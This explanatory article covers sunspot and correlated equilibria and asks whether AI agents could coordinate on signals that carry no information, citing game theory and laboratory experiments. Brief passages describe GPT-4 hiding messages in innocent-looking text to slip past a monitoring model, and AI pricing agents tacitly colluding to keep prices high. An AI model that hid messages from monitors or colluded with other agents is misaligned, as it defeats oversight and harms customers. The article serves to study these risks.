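# AI agents coordinating on signals that carry no information about fundamentals

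## What does it mean to coordinate on a signal that carries no information?

In economics, a sunspot is a random event that affects nobody's payoffs but changes what people do, because each person expects the others to respond to it. Economists introduced the idea in the 1970s and use it to explain why prices and output can swing when nothing real about an economy has changed. The same could in principle happen among AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. Such programs already set prices and trade assets, often alongside others that do the same.

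### Two depositors and a coin

Suppose Ann and Ben have each put 100 dollars into a small bank, which has lent the money out. If both leave it there for a year, each gets 110. If both withdraw today, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, raises only 160, and pays each 80. If only one withdraws, that person gets the full 100 and the other gets the remaining 60.

| | Ben waits | Ben withdraws |
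|---|---|---|
| **Ann waits** | Ann 110, Ben 110 | Ann 60, Ben 100 |
| **Ann withdraws** | Ann 100, Ben 60 | Ann 80, Ben 80 |

Economists call this a game because each participant's payoff depends on what the others do as well. Ann does best by matching Ben. If he waits, she gets 110 by waiting and 100 by withdrawing. If he withdraws, she gets 60 by waiting and 80 by withdrawing. Both waiting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone, and so is both withdrawing. (In a third equilibrium, each independently waits with probability two-thirds.) The payoffs in the table don't determine which equilibrium will occur. That depends on what Ann expects Ben to do, while Ben is trying to work out what she expects of him. If she thinks he will withdraw with probability r, she gets 100 − 20r on average by withdrawing and 110 − 50r by waiting,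 so she withdraws if r is above one-third.

Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the bank opens, and both depositors see it land. Ann and Ben each expect the other to withdraw on tails and wait on heads, and both turn out to be right. Each averages 95, which is 15 less than if both always waited. But neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If Ben follows the coin, Ann would average 85 by always waiting and 90 by always withdrawing. Following the coin is therefore an equilibrium. Withdrawing on heads and waiting on tails is also an equilibrium, as is ignoring the coin.

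*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) supplies the standard vocabulary. An economy's fundamentals are its basic parameters, such as endowments (what people own at the start), preferences and production possibilities. A variable that affects the fundamentals is intrinsic, and any other variable is extrinsic. The bank's loans are fundamentals and the coin is an extrinsic signal, provided that Ann and Ben care only about money and odds. If Ann hated the sight of tails, the coin would affect her preferences and so be intrinsic. Sunspots matter when at least one person's consumption x differs between two states of the world, α and β, that differ only in the extrinsic signal, so that x(α) ≠ x(β). Ann gets 110 on heads and 80 on tails, so the coin matters. In a sunspot equilibrium, behaviour varies with an extrinsic signal because each agent expects the others' behaviour to vary with it.

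The fair coin example doesn't explain why Ann would use the bank at all. If she had known the rule beforehand, she would have expected 95 from the bank and kept her 100 at home. Shell (2007), in *Sunspot Equilibrium*, discusses the same problem in Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's classic model of bank runs, where people who know that a run is coming never deposit. Shell and James Peck later showed that runs set off by a sunspot can still happen when people know the risk before depositing, and that when a run is unlikely enough, the best contract a bank can offer leaves that risk in place. If Ann and Ben roll a die instead and run only on a six, a deposit is worth 105 on average, so they still have reason to use the bank.

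### Where the word comes from

The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons thought that the sun caused business cycles. In *The periodicity of commercial crises, and its physical explanation*, which he read to an Irish statistical society in 1878, he observed that trade depressions recurred about every ten years and attributed this to a "great and wide-spread meteorological influence". He had in mind the cycle of dark spots on the sun, which he believed altered harvests. *Sunspot Theories of Fluctuations* (1997), an encyclopedia article, distinguishes two effects of harvests in his theory, a direct change in total demand and a change in what investors expected. Sunspots were therefore intrinsic in his theory, meaning that they affected the economy through real changes in crops.

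In the 1970s, David Cass and Karl Shell, at the University of Pennsylvania, added a random variable to a model of money to stand for people's arbitrary beliefs. They found that it greatly enlarged the set of possible equilibria, and they called it a sunspot. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *They called it a sunspot*, Shell borrowed the word after remembering a conversation with Clive Granger, who was then studying Jevons. The first audiences were mostly baffled. Costas Azariadis, a young colleague, thought the result was a fluke, but he later published a sunspot model of his own, in 1981.

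In the conference slides *Sunspot Equilibrium*, Shell (2015) apologises for a "totally unfair spoof" of Jevons. Shell seems to have seen some of the irony only in hindsight. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Shell first used the word "sunspot" just to tell a story, and realised only later that Jevons had been writing about the intrinsic kind, which affects fundamentals.

### Four things it is easily confused with

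Coordinating on an irrelevant signal differs from acting on real information. If Ann and Ben both read that the bank's largest borrower has gone bankrupt, both may withdraw, but they are responding to an event that changed the payoff from waiting. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Real sunspots may have some tiny effect on crops, and Shell cites work by Rodolfo Manuelli and James Peck in which a sunspot equilibrium is the limit of ordinary equilibria as uncertainty in the fundamentals shrinks to zero. He borrows a measure from engineering, the gain, which is the volatility of a system's output divided by the volatility of its input. In a pure sunspot equilibrium the gain is infinite. Few signals outside the laboratory are perfectly irrelevant, so it often makes more sense to ask how far the reaction is out of proportion to the news.

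**Sending messages.** Ann could phone Ben and announce that she is withdrawing. She chooses what to tell him, whereas nobody chooses how the coin lands. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that AI agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication. An outsider may struggle to tell which it is. The report describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 hid messages in innocent-looking text and got them past a monitoring model 26% of the time. Words that look like padding to the monitor are still a message, because the sender chose them to inform the receiver.

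**Choosing a focal point.** Ann and Ben might both wait every time because "wait" is the first box on the bank's form and each supposes the other will notice it too. They coordinate without communicating, which language models may well be good at, but they make the same choice every day. With a sunspot, the choice changes when the signal changes, even though payoffs and options stay the same. A focal point can also determine how people interpret a sunspot. For example, tails might come to stand for withdrawing only because it sounds like the unluckier side of the coin.

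**Punishing a rival who deviates** is different from coordinating on a signal that carries no information. Two shops that compete every day can keep prices high if each threatens to answer a price cut with its own. Today's price then depends on yesterday's price, which no longer affects costs or demand. But yesterday's price is evidence of what the rival did, and the threat works by making a cut unprofitable, whereas Ann doesn't withdraw on tails to punish Ben.

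### What it needs, and what agents could use

Agents can coordinate on such a signal only if more than one outcome is self-consistent. Suppose the government guaranteed that anyone who waits will get 110 whatever the others do. Ann would then wait however the coin landed. The outcomes need not all exist without the signal, since Cass and Shell construct an economy with a single equilibrium without sunspots and at least one more once people can respond to them.

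It also needs a signal that all the agents can see, or at least closely related signals. Shell notes that the randomising device need not be public. The bank example shows roughly how closely related the signals must be. Suppose Ann and Ben each get a private report of a fair coin toss, and the two reports agree with probability c whichever side Ann's report shows. After a report of tails, Ann withdraws if c is above one-third, by the earlier calculation. After a report of heads, she waits only if c is above two-thirds. So both depositors will follow their reports as long as the reports agree more than two-thirds of the time, and on days when the reports differ, one will withdraw while the other waits.

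The agents also need to read the signal the same way. If Ann withdraws on tails and Ben on heads, they always make different choices and average 80 each, the same as in a permanent run. The shared reading has to come from something other than the coin. People might get it from a rumour, an instruction or a series of coincidences they all remember. AI agents might get it from having played one another before or from having learned from the same text.

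Suitable signals are not hard to find. Shell remarks that where expectations can depend on sunspots, there is roughly as much room for them to depend on calendar time. AI agents can get the time from a computer's clock. Most candidate signals can also carry information about fundamentals, so anyone who suspects that agents are coordinating on a sunspot has to rule that out first.

| Signal | Why agents might share it | How it could carry information after all |
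|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Their computers keep the same time | Demand varies over the day |
| Date | It often appears in an agent's instructions | Paydays, holidays, contract deadlines |
| Last digits of a stock price | Anyone with a market feed sees them | Traders favour round numbers |
| Shared random seed (the number from which a program generates its "random" choices) | Their operators kept the same default setting | Hardly at all, unless somebody picked it on purpose |
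| Past play | Each agent keeps a record of earlier rounds | It shows how the others behave, and an agent can choose its moves in order to be seen |

Past play is hard to classify because the same sequence of old prices can serve as a meaningless cue, a message or grounds for punishment.

### A test

An experimenter can separate these cases by drawing the signal at random, holding every payoff fixed, and checking whether the agents' actions change together with the signal. In the bank game, the experimenter compares how often Ann and Ben both withdraw after tails with how often they both withdraw after heads. A difference can't come from news about the bank, because the payoffs are the same in every round. The signal also can't be a message from an agent or a record of conduct that a rival could punish, because the experimenter draws it. A focal point that never varies would lead to the same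 choice after heads and tails.

Actions can still move together with a signal for a reason that has nothing to do with the other player. Two copies of one language model might both become more cautious whenever they read the word "tails", and they would then withdraw together without either forming any expectation about the other. A further control is to tell Ann that Ben did not see the toss. If she still withdraws on tails, she was not doing so because of what she expected Ben to do.

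A negative result proves less than a positive one, because ignoring the coin is always an equilibrium in the bank game. Agents that ignore it in one experiment may lack a shared interpretation of that coin, and could follow a different signal, or the same one after more experience with it.

### Why ask this of AI agents

In their handbook chapter *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey what could happen to markets when software does much of the buying, selling and bargaining. The chapter doesn't mention sunspots, but Hadfield and Koh, like Hammond and colleagues, describe several features of AI agents that are relevant to the conditions above. Connecting those features to sunspots is an inference.

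The most obvious feature is copying. A developer pays once to train a model, and customers can then run millions of instances of it, by Hammond and colleagues' estimate. Hadfield and Koh worry that copies of one agent, inside a firm and across firms, will make the same mistakes at the same time, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling out. They give the 2010 "Flash Crash" as an example of this fragility. About a trillion dollars of market value vanished in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made it worse. Identical mistakes are not yet coordination, since they require no beliefs about other agents. But copying is a likely source of the shared reading, because an agent that knows it faces its own copy can guess how the copy will interpret tails from how it would interpret tails itself.

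Similarity between agents can also make a signal unnecessary. Hammond and colleagues discuss a line of reasoning in which an agent expects a sufficiently similar opponent to choose whatever it chooses. Two copies that reasoned this way in the bank game would compare 110 with 80, wait every time and not need the coin. This would be good for depositors. Two sellers that reasoned this way could settle on a high price without a sunspot, and their customers would be no better off than if the sellers had used one.

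Agents that read the same data feeds and carry the same date in their instructions have many common signals they could coordinate on, whether or not anyone meant to provide them. Software can also play the same game thousands of times in the time a human manager takes to review one price, which gives an accidental pattern far more chances to become a habit. Hammond and colleagues list the speed and scale of AI systems among the reasons collusion between them could be inscrutable. An investigator who looked for messages or a change in costs would find neither, and might not think to check whether prices varied with the time.

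The last reason is that nobody can yet determine an agent's motives by examining its internal workings. Hadfield and Koh argue that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They add that there is relatively little research on whether AI agents hold stable beliefs, or what they believe about others' beliefs. A sunspot equilibrium depends on those beliefs, so for now the evidence must come mostly from observing how agents respond when the signal changes.

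## When can such a signal change what rational agents do?

Theory gives fairly exact conditions under which a signal that carries no information can affect agents who make no mistakes. Suppose two sellers of the same product each choose a high or low price every morning without knowing the other's choice. Each earns 3 if both price high, 2 if both price low, and nothing if their prices differ.

| | Seller B prices high | Seller B prices low |
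|---|---|---|
| **Seller A prices high** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Seller A prices low** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a public signal reads "high" with probability q and "low" otherwise, and each seller expects the other to set the price it names. A seller that follows the signal earns 3 on a "high" day and 2 on a "low" day, while setting the other price earns it 0 on either day. These payoffs don't depend on q, so following the signal is an equilibrium however often "low" comes up. Each seller averages 2 + q. If both ignored the signal and always priced high, each would earn 3 every day, but a seller that did this alone would earn 0 on "low" days. Customers pay more on "high" days than on "low" days for reasons unrelated to costs or demand.

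### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann, a game theorist, introduced the general concept behind this example in 1974. As Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes it, chance draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and suggests to each agent its own part, without revealing the rest. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by departing from its suggestion while the others follow theirs. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, states the condition as an inequality, which in simpler notation requires, for every agent and every pair of its actions a and b, that

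Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0.

Here s ranges over the other agents' possible actions, p(a, s) is the probability that this agent hears a and the others hear s, and u is the agent's payoff. The sum measures what the agent gains on average by playing a rather than b when it hears a. For a seller who hears "low", the condition is 2 × p(low, low) − 3 × p(low, high) ≥ 0. With a public signal, the sellers always hear the same thing, so p(low, high) is zero and the condition always holds.

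After each reading of a public signal, rational agents must play a Nash equilibrium, so a public signal can only switch them between Nash equilibria. Private suggestions can give both agents more than any mix of Nash equilibria would. Aumann illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two agents each either yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that agent gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0. Chance picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one agent yields, each with probability one-third, and each agent is told only its own part. An agent told to stand firm knows that the other will yield, and prefers 7 to 6. An agent told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or stand firm, so it expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from standing firm. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. Under any mix of the game's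 Nash equilibria, the worse-off agent gets at most 4⅔.

Aumann proved that agents' actions follow a correlated equilibrium, even without a device that hands out suggestions, if the agents start from the same probabilities and each always chooses the best action given what it knows. Each agent's private knowledge serves as its suggestion, so an outsider who recorded the actions could find them correlated even though no device was involved. The assumption of common starting probabilities is strong, because it implies that every difference of opinion comes from a difference in information or experience.

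Brandl derives the same concept from the requirements a sensible rule for selecting joint behaviour should meet. Mainly, the rule must never recommend an action when another is better whatever the others do, must treat actions with identical payoffs interchangeably, and must still apply when payoffs are uncertain. Only correlated equilibrium satisfies these requirements together with some technical conditions. A weaker notion, coarse correlated equilibrium, requires only that an agent do at least as well by always following the recommendations as by committing in advance to one fixed action. The two notions coincide when each agent has two actions, as the sellers do.

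### Games in which no signal works

If instead the cheaper seller takes all the customers when prices differ, it earns 4 and the other still earns nothing. Pricing low is then better whatever the rival does, since a seller earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival prices high and 2 instead of 0 if the rival prices low. A seller told to price high would earn less by obeying, however the suggestions are correlated. The only correlated equilibrium is for both to price low every day, so no signal, public or private, can raise the price. Aumann makes the same point about a prisoner's dilemma in which two players could each average 3 instead of 1 by tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom, but the player who lost the toss would refuse to be exploited.

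In any game with a single correlated equilibrium, rational agents' joint behaviour must follow that one distribution, whatever such signals they see. If the equilibrium involves randomising, an agent may use a private signal to pick its action, but the distribution of outcomes stays the same.

Price competition on a single day usually resembles the second version of the game more than the first, because undercutting a rival normally wins customers. A signal alone therefore usually can't sustain high prices. When sellers compete repeatedly, the threat of punishment for undercutting can make high prices self-consistent as well as low ones, and a signal can then switch the sellers between the two.

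### Markets in which sunspots cannot matter

In a large market, nobody faces an identifiable rival, and people respond only to prices. Cass and Shell proved that sunspots have no effect in such a market under conditions that economists once treated as standard. In their model, the world is in state α (sunspots) or state β (no sunspots), and people can buy securities that pay a dollar in only one of the two. Markets are complete, so people can trade every good for delivery in either state. If everyone can use these markets, agrees on how likely each state is, and dislikes risk, nobody's consumption depends on sunspots in any equilibrium.

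The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Ann eats 12 loaves in state α and 8 in state β, while Ben eats 8 and 12, and the states are equally likely. Sunspots don't affect endowments, so the total supply is 20 loaves in both states, enough to give each of them the average of 10. Both would prefer this because they dislike risk. But by a standard theorem, a competitive equilibrium with complete markets leaves no way to make somebody better off without making someone else worse off, so the original arrangement can't have been an equilibrium. In other words, people with the same beliefs who dislike risk won't take opposite sides of a bet, even a fair one.

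Each assumption matters. If Ann thinks sunspots are more likely than Ben does, the two will bet with each other, and their consumption will depend on the outcome. Cass and Shell therefore conclude that sunspots must matter when beliefs differ, and they set that case aside as too easy. Shell later listed other departures that can allow sunspots to matter, including missing securities, an infinite horizon, indivisible goods and sellers large enough to affect prices. None of these guarantees that sunspots will matter. Shell cites a result by Gaetano Antinolfi and Todd Keister that a few well-chosen options can be enough to prevent sunspots from having an effect, even when most of the possible securities are missing.

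Cass and Shell argue that sunspots can matter even when markets are complete, because anyone born after the sunspot appears is too late to insure against it. This answers the objection that large swings caused by sunspots would create a demand for insurance, so somebody would open the missing market and the swings would stop. In the extreme case where nobody can trade securities that insure against sunspots, Cass and Shell show that a sunspot equilibrium exists exactly when the economy has at least two ordinary equilibria. People expect one set of prices if there were sunspots and another if there were not, and each set comes about because they expect it.

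### A sunspot equilibrium that is not a lottery

So far, a sunspot has only selected among outcomes that were possible without it. In Cass and Shell's economy, which has a single ordinary equilibrium, a sunspot can lead to an outcome that would otherwise be impossible. The economy has two goods and three people. A and B are alive early enough to trade securities before the sunspot. The third person arrives after it and can trade only goods.

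With sunspots, A and B can agree that A pays B in state α and B pays A in state β. They have different tastes, so moving income between them changes demand and makes the relative price of the two goods higher in α than in β. That price difference changes how useful an extra dollar is to each of them in each state, which gives them a reason to make the very bet that causes it. Prices in either state need not match those of the ordinary equilibrium, so this can't be a lottery over ordinary equilibria. The third person faces the resulting prices despite having no part in the deal.

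Whether these swings are harmful depends on how one counts people. Someone who did not yet know the state would prefer the average of the two outcomes, as in the loaves example, so the swings are inefficient by the usual standard. Cass and Shell also propose a weaker standard, which treats a person born into state α and the same person born into state β as two different people. Every equilibrium in their model is efficient by this standard, because no reallocation could help one of the two without hurting someone else. They lean towards the weaker standard but note that anyone who keeps the usual one has a reason to want government action against sunspots.

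### Work, money and self-fulfilling prophecies

Costas Azariadis's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (1981) brought sunspots into an economy with production. According to Shell, overlapping generations in this economy choose how much to work, and the sunspot cycles come from a backward-bending offer curve. Roughly, this means that beyond some point people work less as the reward for working rises.

A simplified version of the model shows how belief in the signal becomes self-fulfilling. Everyone works when young, sells what they make for money, and spends all the money when old. The amount of money is fixed, so prices are high when output is low. Working n hours produces n units of the good, and a person who works n hours and later consumes c units has utility −n − 1/(2c²). If the young choose their hours to maximise expected utility, today's output equals the expected value of 1/(tomorrow's output)².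 Without a signal, the only steady level of output is 1.

Now suppose an irrelevant sign marks each period as "busy" or "slack", and people expect output of 1.1 in busy periods and 0.9 in slack ones. A slack period follows a busy one with probability 0.67, and a busy period follows a slack one with probability 0.82. In a busy period, the expected value of 1/(output tomorrow)² is 0.33 × 0.826 + 0.67 × 1.235, which is 1.1. In a slack period, it is 0.82 × 0.826 + 0.18 × 1.235, which is 0.9, so people's expectations are correct in both cases. The young work hard in busy periods because they expect that goods will probably be scarce and expensive when they are old, and they want to be able to afford them. Prices are about 22% higher in slack periods, although the workers and the technology are the same.

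The signal has to help predict the next signal. A fresh coin toss every period would have no effect in this economy, because the young could not use it to predict the prices they will face when they are old. A signal that alternates almost regularly works much better. In *Sunspots and Cycles*, Azariadis and Guesnerie (1986) give a sufficient condition for steady two-event sunspot equilibria in the simplest economy of this kind, and work out how these equilibria relate to cycles that repeat without any randomness.

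### How the two concepts fit together

Sunspot equilibrium came from the study of markets and correlated equilibrium from game theory, and the two overlap only partly. Peck and Shell (1991), in *Market Uncertainty*, compare them in market games, where each trader is large enough to affect prices. Every correlated equilibrium of the market game is also an equilibrium, with or without sunspots, of a related game that adds securities. The converse is false because securities let people move income from one state to another, as A and B did, whereas a correlated equilibrium has to hold without such payments. Peck and Shell also find that random outcomes are possible in these games whenever the traders could gain by trading their initial holdings, which is nearly always the case in practice. Markets with a few large sellers are therefore more exposed to this randomness than the textbook competitive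 market.

A signal can change what rational agents do even if only some of them observe it. *Asymmetric Information and Sunspot Equilibria* (Aumann, Peck and Shell, 1988) describes traders who each own 10 units of good 1 and can see the sunspot, and others who each own 10 units of good 2 and cannot. The sunspot has two states, α and β, and with many traders α has probability one-fifth. The informed traders each offer 2 units of good 1 in α and 8 in β. The uninformed traders always offer 5 units of good 2 each, because the gain from offering more in β balances the loss from offering more in α. The price of good 1 is therefore 2.5 units of good 2 in α and 0.625 in β. This fourfold swing affects the uninformed traders too, and it can occur even when the economy has just one equilibrium without sunspots. *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (Maskin and Tirole, 1987) studies a finite economy in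 which the randomness affects the outcome if and only if agents observe it differently.

### When each seller has its own signal

Suppose the first version of the sellers' game has no public signal. Instead, each seller gets a private report that is "high" or "low" equally often, and the two reports match with probability r. If the rival follows its report, a seller who hears "low" earns 2r on average by pricing low and 3(1 − r) by pricing high, so following the report is best if r is at least 0.6. A seller who hears "high" earns 3r by pricing high and 2(1 − r) by pricing low, so following is best if r is at least 0.4. The threshold is higher after "low" because sellers earn more when they match on a high price than on a low one. If each seller expects the other to follow its report, both will therefore follow their reports as long as r is at least 0.6.

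At r = 0.6, the sellers' prices clash on two days out of five, and each seller earns an average of only 1.5. Each would earn 2 if both always priced low, but neither can gain by being the only one to ignore its report. Agents can therefore keep following weakly related signals even though doing so hurts all of them.

The two reports also have to match often enough whether a seller hears "high" or "low", and a high overall rate of agreement doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each report is "high" nine times out of ten, independently of the other. The reports then match on 82% of days. But a seller who hears "low" knows that the other has probably heard "high", so it would ignore the report, because it expects a payoff of 0.2 from following it and 2.7 from pricing high.

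Much depends on the sellers having only two prices to choose from. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *The Power of Sunspots*, analyse a game in which two players each choose a number from an interval and earn more the closer their choices are. Any shared number is an equilibrium. They prove that no equilibrium depends on private signals if two conditions hold. The payoff must be a strictly concave function of the distance between the choices, so that each further step apart lowers the payoff by more than the last, and one player's signal must not fully reveal the other's. They then based an experiment in Berlin on this result.

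With the quadratic loss they used, a player's best choice is the probability-weighted average of the other player's possible choices. Suppose private signals of 0 and 100 match 90% of the time and the other player copies its signal. After seeing 0, the best choice is 10, because the other player may have seen 100. If both players adjust this way and choose 10 or 90, the best reply becomes 18 or 82, and then 24.4 or 75.6. Each round brings the choices 20% closer to 50, and the process can stop only when the signals no longer affect the choices. If the signals always matched, there would be nothing to hedge against, and copying them would be an equilibrium. The set of equilibria therefore changes abruptly when signals go from almost always matching to always matching.

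A seller with only two prices cannot hedge by a small amount, so signals that match 60% of the time are good enough. Real prices usually come in fine steps, so the lemma may describe them better than the two-price case does, but its result depends heavily on how losses grow as choices move apart. Fehr and colleagues give a counterexample in which the loss is proportional to the distance between the choices, the signals match 75% of the time, and copying one's private signal is an equilibrium. Private signals can also matter when choices must be whole numbers. If the signals match about 90% of the time, players can respond to them with numbers up to 5 apart, because the ideal hedge is less than half a unit and rounds to zero. For sellers, private signals should stop affecting prices if a small price gap costs almost nothing, but they may still matter if the more expensive seller loses a large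 block of customers at once.

### Small doubts about fundamentals

The main objection to sunspot theory is that its multiple equilibria are often a by-product of assuming that everybody knows the fundamentals exactly and knows that the others do too. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin made this argument, building on work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. In a global game, each agent instead gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fundamentals. Even tiny errors can leave only one equilibrium, in which case a sunspot cannot change what rational agents do.

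Suppose that charging the high price carries an extra cost k, which might be negative, and that each seller sees k with a small error of its own. Whatever the rival does, pricing low is best if k is above 3 and pricing high is best if k is below −2. A seller whose reading is just under 3 thinks the rival's reading is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is at least an even chance that the rival will price low. The seller's expected payoff is then at most 1.5 − k from pricing high and at least 1 from pricing low, so it prices low as well. This lowers the point above which everyone prices low, and repeating the argument lowers it further until k = 0.5, where 1.5 − k equals 1. Similar reasoning, starting from −2 and working upwards, shows that sellers price high up to the same point. So the sellers price high if k is below 0.5 and low if it is above. In the original game k is 0, so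 they would always price high and no public coin could make any difference.

That would be bad for customers, but the fundamentals would at least explain the high prices. The argument works only if extreme values of k are possible and the sellers' doubts are private. If the sellers were two copies of one program reading k from the same data feed, they would make the same error, each could count on the other making it, and both equilibria would return.

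Sunspots can still matter when uncertainty about fundamentals is small, depending largely on what each agent observes. Manuelli and Peck's *Sunspot-like effects of random endowments*, the source of the limit result discussed earlier, also finds that shocks to fundamentals can make prices overreact through expectations, even when the shocks are not small.

### Private sunspots

In a newer reply, *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack* (Mitkov, 2025), agents are still never perfectly sure of each other, but their doubt comes from the sunspot instead of the fundamentals. The agents can attack a regime, as speculators do when they bet against a currency, and a defender, such as a central bank, makes a hidden choice that affects what a successful attack is worth. Standard global-game methods don't fit this case because they assume that nature sets the fundamental, whereas here the defender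 sets it in response to how likely an attack is.

Suppose attacking costs each of two attackers 1 and brings a prize only if both attack. The defender prepares better when attacks are more likely, so the prize is 4 − 4q, where q is the probability of an attack. With a public sunspot, each attacker knows what the other will do and attacks on the agreed sign if the prize is at least 1. Any attack probability up to 75% is then possible, and the theory doesn't determine which one occurs. Critics have long complained about this indeterminacy in sunspot models.

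Now suppose each attacker sees the sunspot with a tiny error of its own and attacks if its reading is above some cut-off. An attacker whose reading falls exactly on the cut-off thinks the other attacker's reading is equally likely to be above or below it. For the cut-off to be stable, this attacker must be indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so half the prize must equal the cost of 1. The prize is therefore 2 and q is 50%. Mitkov proves a general version of this for a large group of attackers. As long as they respond to sunspots at all, the probability of an attack has a single value, which changes smoothly with the fundamentals. In a global game, by contrast, once the errors become negligible, an attack is either certain to happen or certain not to, with a sudden jump between the two. Mitkov also applies the method to bank runs.

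The result depends on the defender, whose response makes the attacker at the cut-off indifferent. The two sellers face no such player. Suppose they have come to price high before noon and low afterwards, and their clocks disagree by up to a second. A seller whose clock shows exactly noon thinks the rival is equally likely to price high or low. It expects 1.5 from the high price and 1 from the low one, so it prices high. A seller whose clock shows a moment later does the same, as long as the chance that the rival is also past noon is below 0.6. The changeover therefore moves later, and since the same reasoning applies at each new changeover time, no rule of this kind is an equilibrium. Always pricing high and always pricing low are still equilibria.

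This unravelling is fragile. Mitkov considers a variation in which both agents see exactly the same thing with probability λ, and finds that the predicted chance of an attack then depends on λ as well as fundamentals. For the sellers, a probability λ that the clocks agree exactly raises the chance of a match at the changeover from one-half to (1 + λ)/2. The required chance is 0.6, so the noon rule survives if λ is at least 0.2. Sellers whose programs set prices at half past each hour would never act close enough to noon for a second's disagreement to matter, so for them the clock is as good as a public signal.

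## Do people coordinate on such signals in experiments?

In most of the examples so far, people could either follow an irrelevant signal or ignore it without making a mistake, so theory alone can't predict their choice. Economists have tested this in laboratories since the early 1990s, paying people according to their choices. Some groups have followed such signals almost perfectly, while others have ignored them.

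### A blinking square

Marimon, Spear and Sunder (1993) ran the first experiment on this question, reported in *Expectationally-Driven Market Volatility*. They set up a small economy of overlapping generations, in which prices could hold steady or alternate between high and low. A square blinked on every participant's screen, red in odd periods and yellow in even ones. For the first 16 to 20 periods, the experimenters also varied the size of each generation in step with the square, which made prices alternate. They then fixed the size of the generations and left the square blinking.

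In four of the five sessions, participants kept forecasting alternating prices, according to a review of earlier work by Fehr and colleagues. *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2013) adds that the price swings were smaller than during training and tended to fade towards the end. The cycles appeared only in groups that had first experienced the real shocks.

The result is ambiguous because the square was perfectly predictable. A participant who ignored it but remembered that high prices had always followed low ones would have made the same forecasts as one who watched it. To tell the two apart, the experimenters would have needed a square that changed colour at random, or a comparison group with the same training but no square. The experiment suggests that expectations can keep a price cycle going for a while after its real cause has gone, but it doesn't establish that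 the square played any part.

### Forecasts chosen by a coin

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, avoided this problem by tossing a coin. Five buyers and five sellers traded a good whose value to buyers and cost to sellers depended on the market price. Both were high if the price was above a threshold and low if it was below, so either a high or a low price could sustain itself. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one, so the group had no obvious favourite. Before each trading period, the coin toss determined whether the experimenters announced "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". In a training phase, participants had already seen each price together with the matching announcement.

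The effect depended on how people traded. In a call market, traders submit sealed bids and offers, and a single price then clears the market. Prices followed the coin in every call-market session. In a double auction, bids and offers appear on everyone's screen as they arrive, and prices followed the coin in only four of nine sessions. Duffy and Fisher attribute the difference to how fast information flows. Watching the bids gives a trader better evidence of where the price is heading than the coin does. Traders who would earn more at the other price can also try to push the market towards it.

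The announcements had no effect when the experimenters changed the words to "sunshine" and "rain" and didn't train participants to connect them with prices. Duffy and Fisher conclude that people need a common understanding of what the signal means. But the wording and the training changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

### The Berlin experiment

Earlier experimenters had either taught people to link the signal with an outcome or presented it as a forecast or a piece of advice. Fehr and colleagues did neither. In their game, which researchers have since adapted for language models, 288 students in Berlin played for 80 periods in fixed groups of six. In each period the software paired the members of a group at random, and both members of a pair chose a whole number from 0 to 100. Each then earned

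200 − (distance between the two numbers)² / 50

points. Two players who both chose 30 got 200 points each. If one chose 30 and the other 50, they got 192 each, and if one chose 0 and the other 100, they got nothing. Before starting, everyone had to answer questions correctly about how the payoffs worked, which made it clear that the signals didn't affect them.

Without a signal, 50 is the natural choice. It guarantees at least 150 points whatever the partner does, and it is the best reply for someone who thinks every number is equally likely. Choosing 0 or 100 risks getting nothing. The signals could only be 0 or 100, so they pointed to the riskiest choices. The average distance of people's choices from 50 therefore measures how strongly the signals influenced them.

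The computer first drew a hidden number, 0 or 100 with equal probability. It then drew signals that matched the hidden number 75% of the time, or 95% in one treatment. In another treatment, it showed the hidden number itself to each player with probability 90%. The table gives the results of all seven treatments. In the table, a group has a common strategy if at least four of its six members followed the same rule, to within three points, in periods 70 to 79. The distances and payoffs are averages over the whole game.

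| What each player saw | Groups | Common strategy near the end | Average distance from 50 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6 | All chose 50 | 0.81 | 199.2 |
| A private signal that matched the partner's 62.5% of the time | 6 | All chose 50 | 2.51 | 196.7 |
| A private signal that matched the partner's 90.5% of the time | 6 | 3 chose 50, 2 chose 10 or 90, 1 had none | 17.25 | 188.6 |
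| The hidden number, with probability 90% | 6 | 4 chose 50, 2 followed the number | 13.86 | 190.7 |
| One public signal | 6 | All followed it | 46.69 | 195.4 |
| Two public signals | 6 | All chose the average of the two | 30.50 | 194.7 |
| One public and one private signal | 12 | 5 followed the public signal, 2 chose 25 or 75 according to it, 1 chose 50, 4 had none | 31.57 | 189.6 |

All six groups with one public signal came to follow it, half of them within about five periods. People followed it because they expected their partners to, not simply because the number on the screen stuck in their minds. The evidence is the treatment with weakly related private signals, where players also saw a 0 or a 100, which matched the hidden number 75% of the time. The main difference was that their partners might have seen something else. In the first period, 9 of these 36 players chose the number they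 saw or one next to it, compared with 21 of the 36 who saw a public signal. By the end, every group with the weak private signals had gone back to 50.

Players coordinated almost as easily with two public signals as with one. They chose 0 if both signals were 0, 100 if both were 100, and 50 if the signals differed. Nobody had suggested this rule, and any other rule they all followed would have paid just as well.

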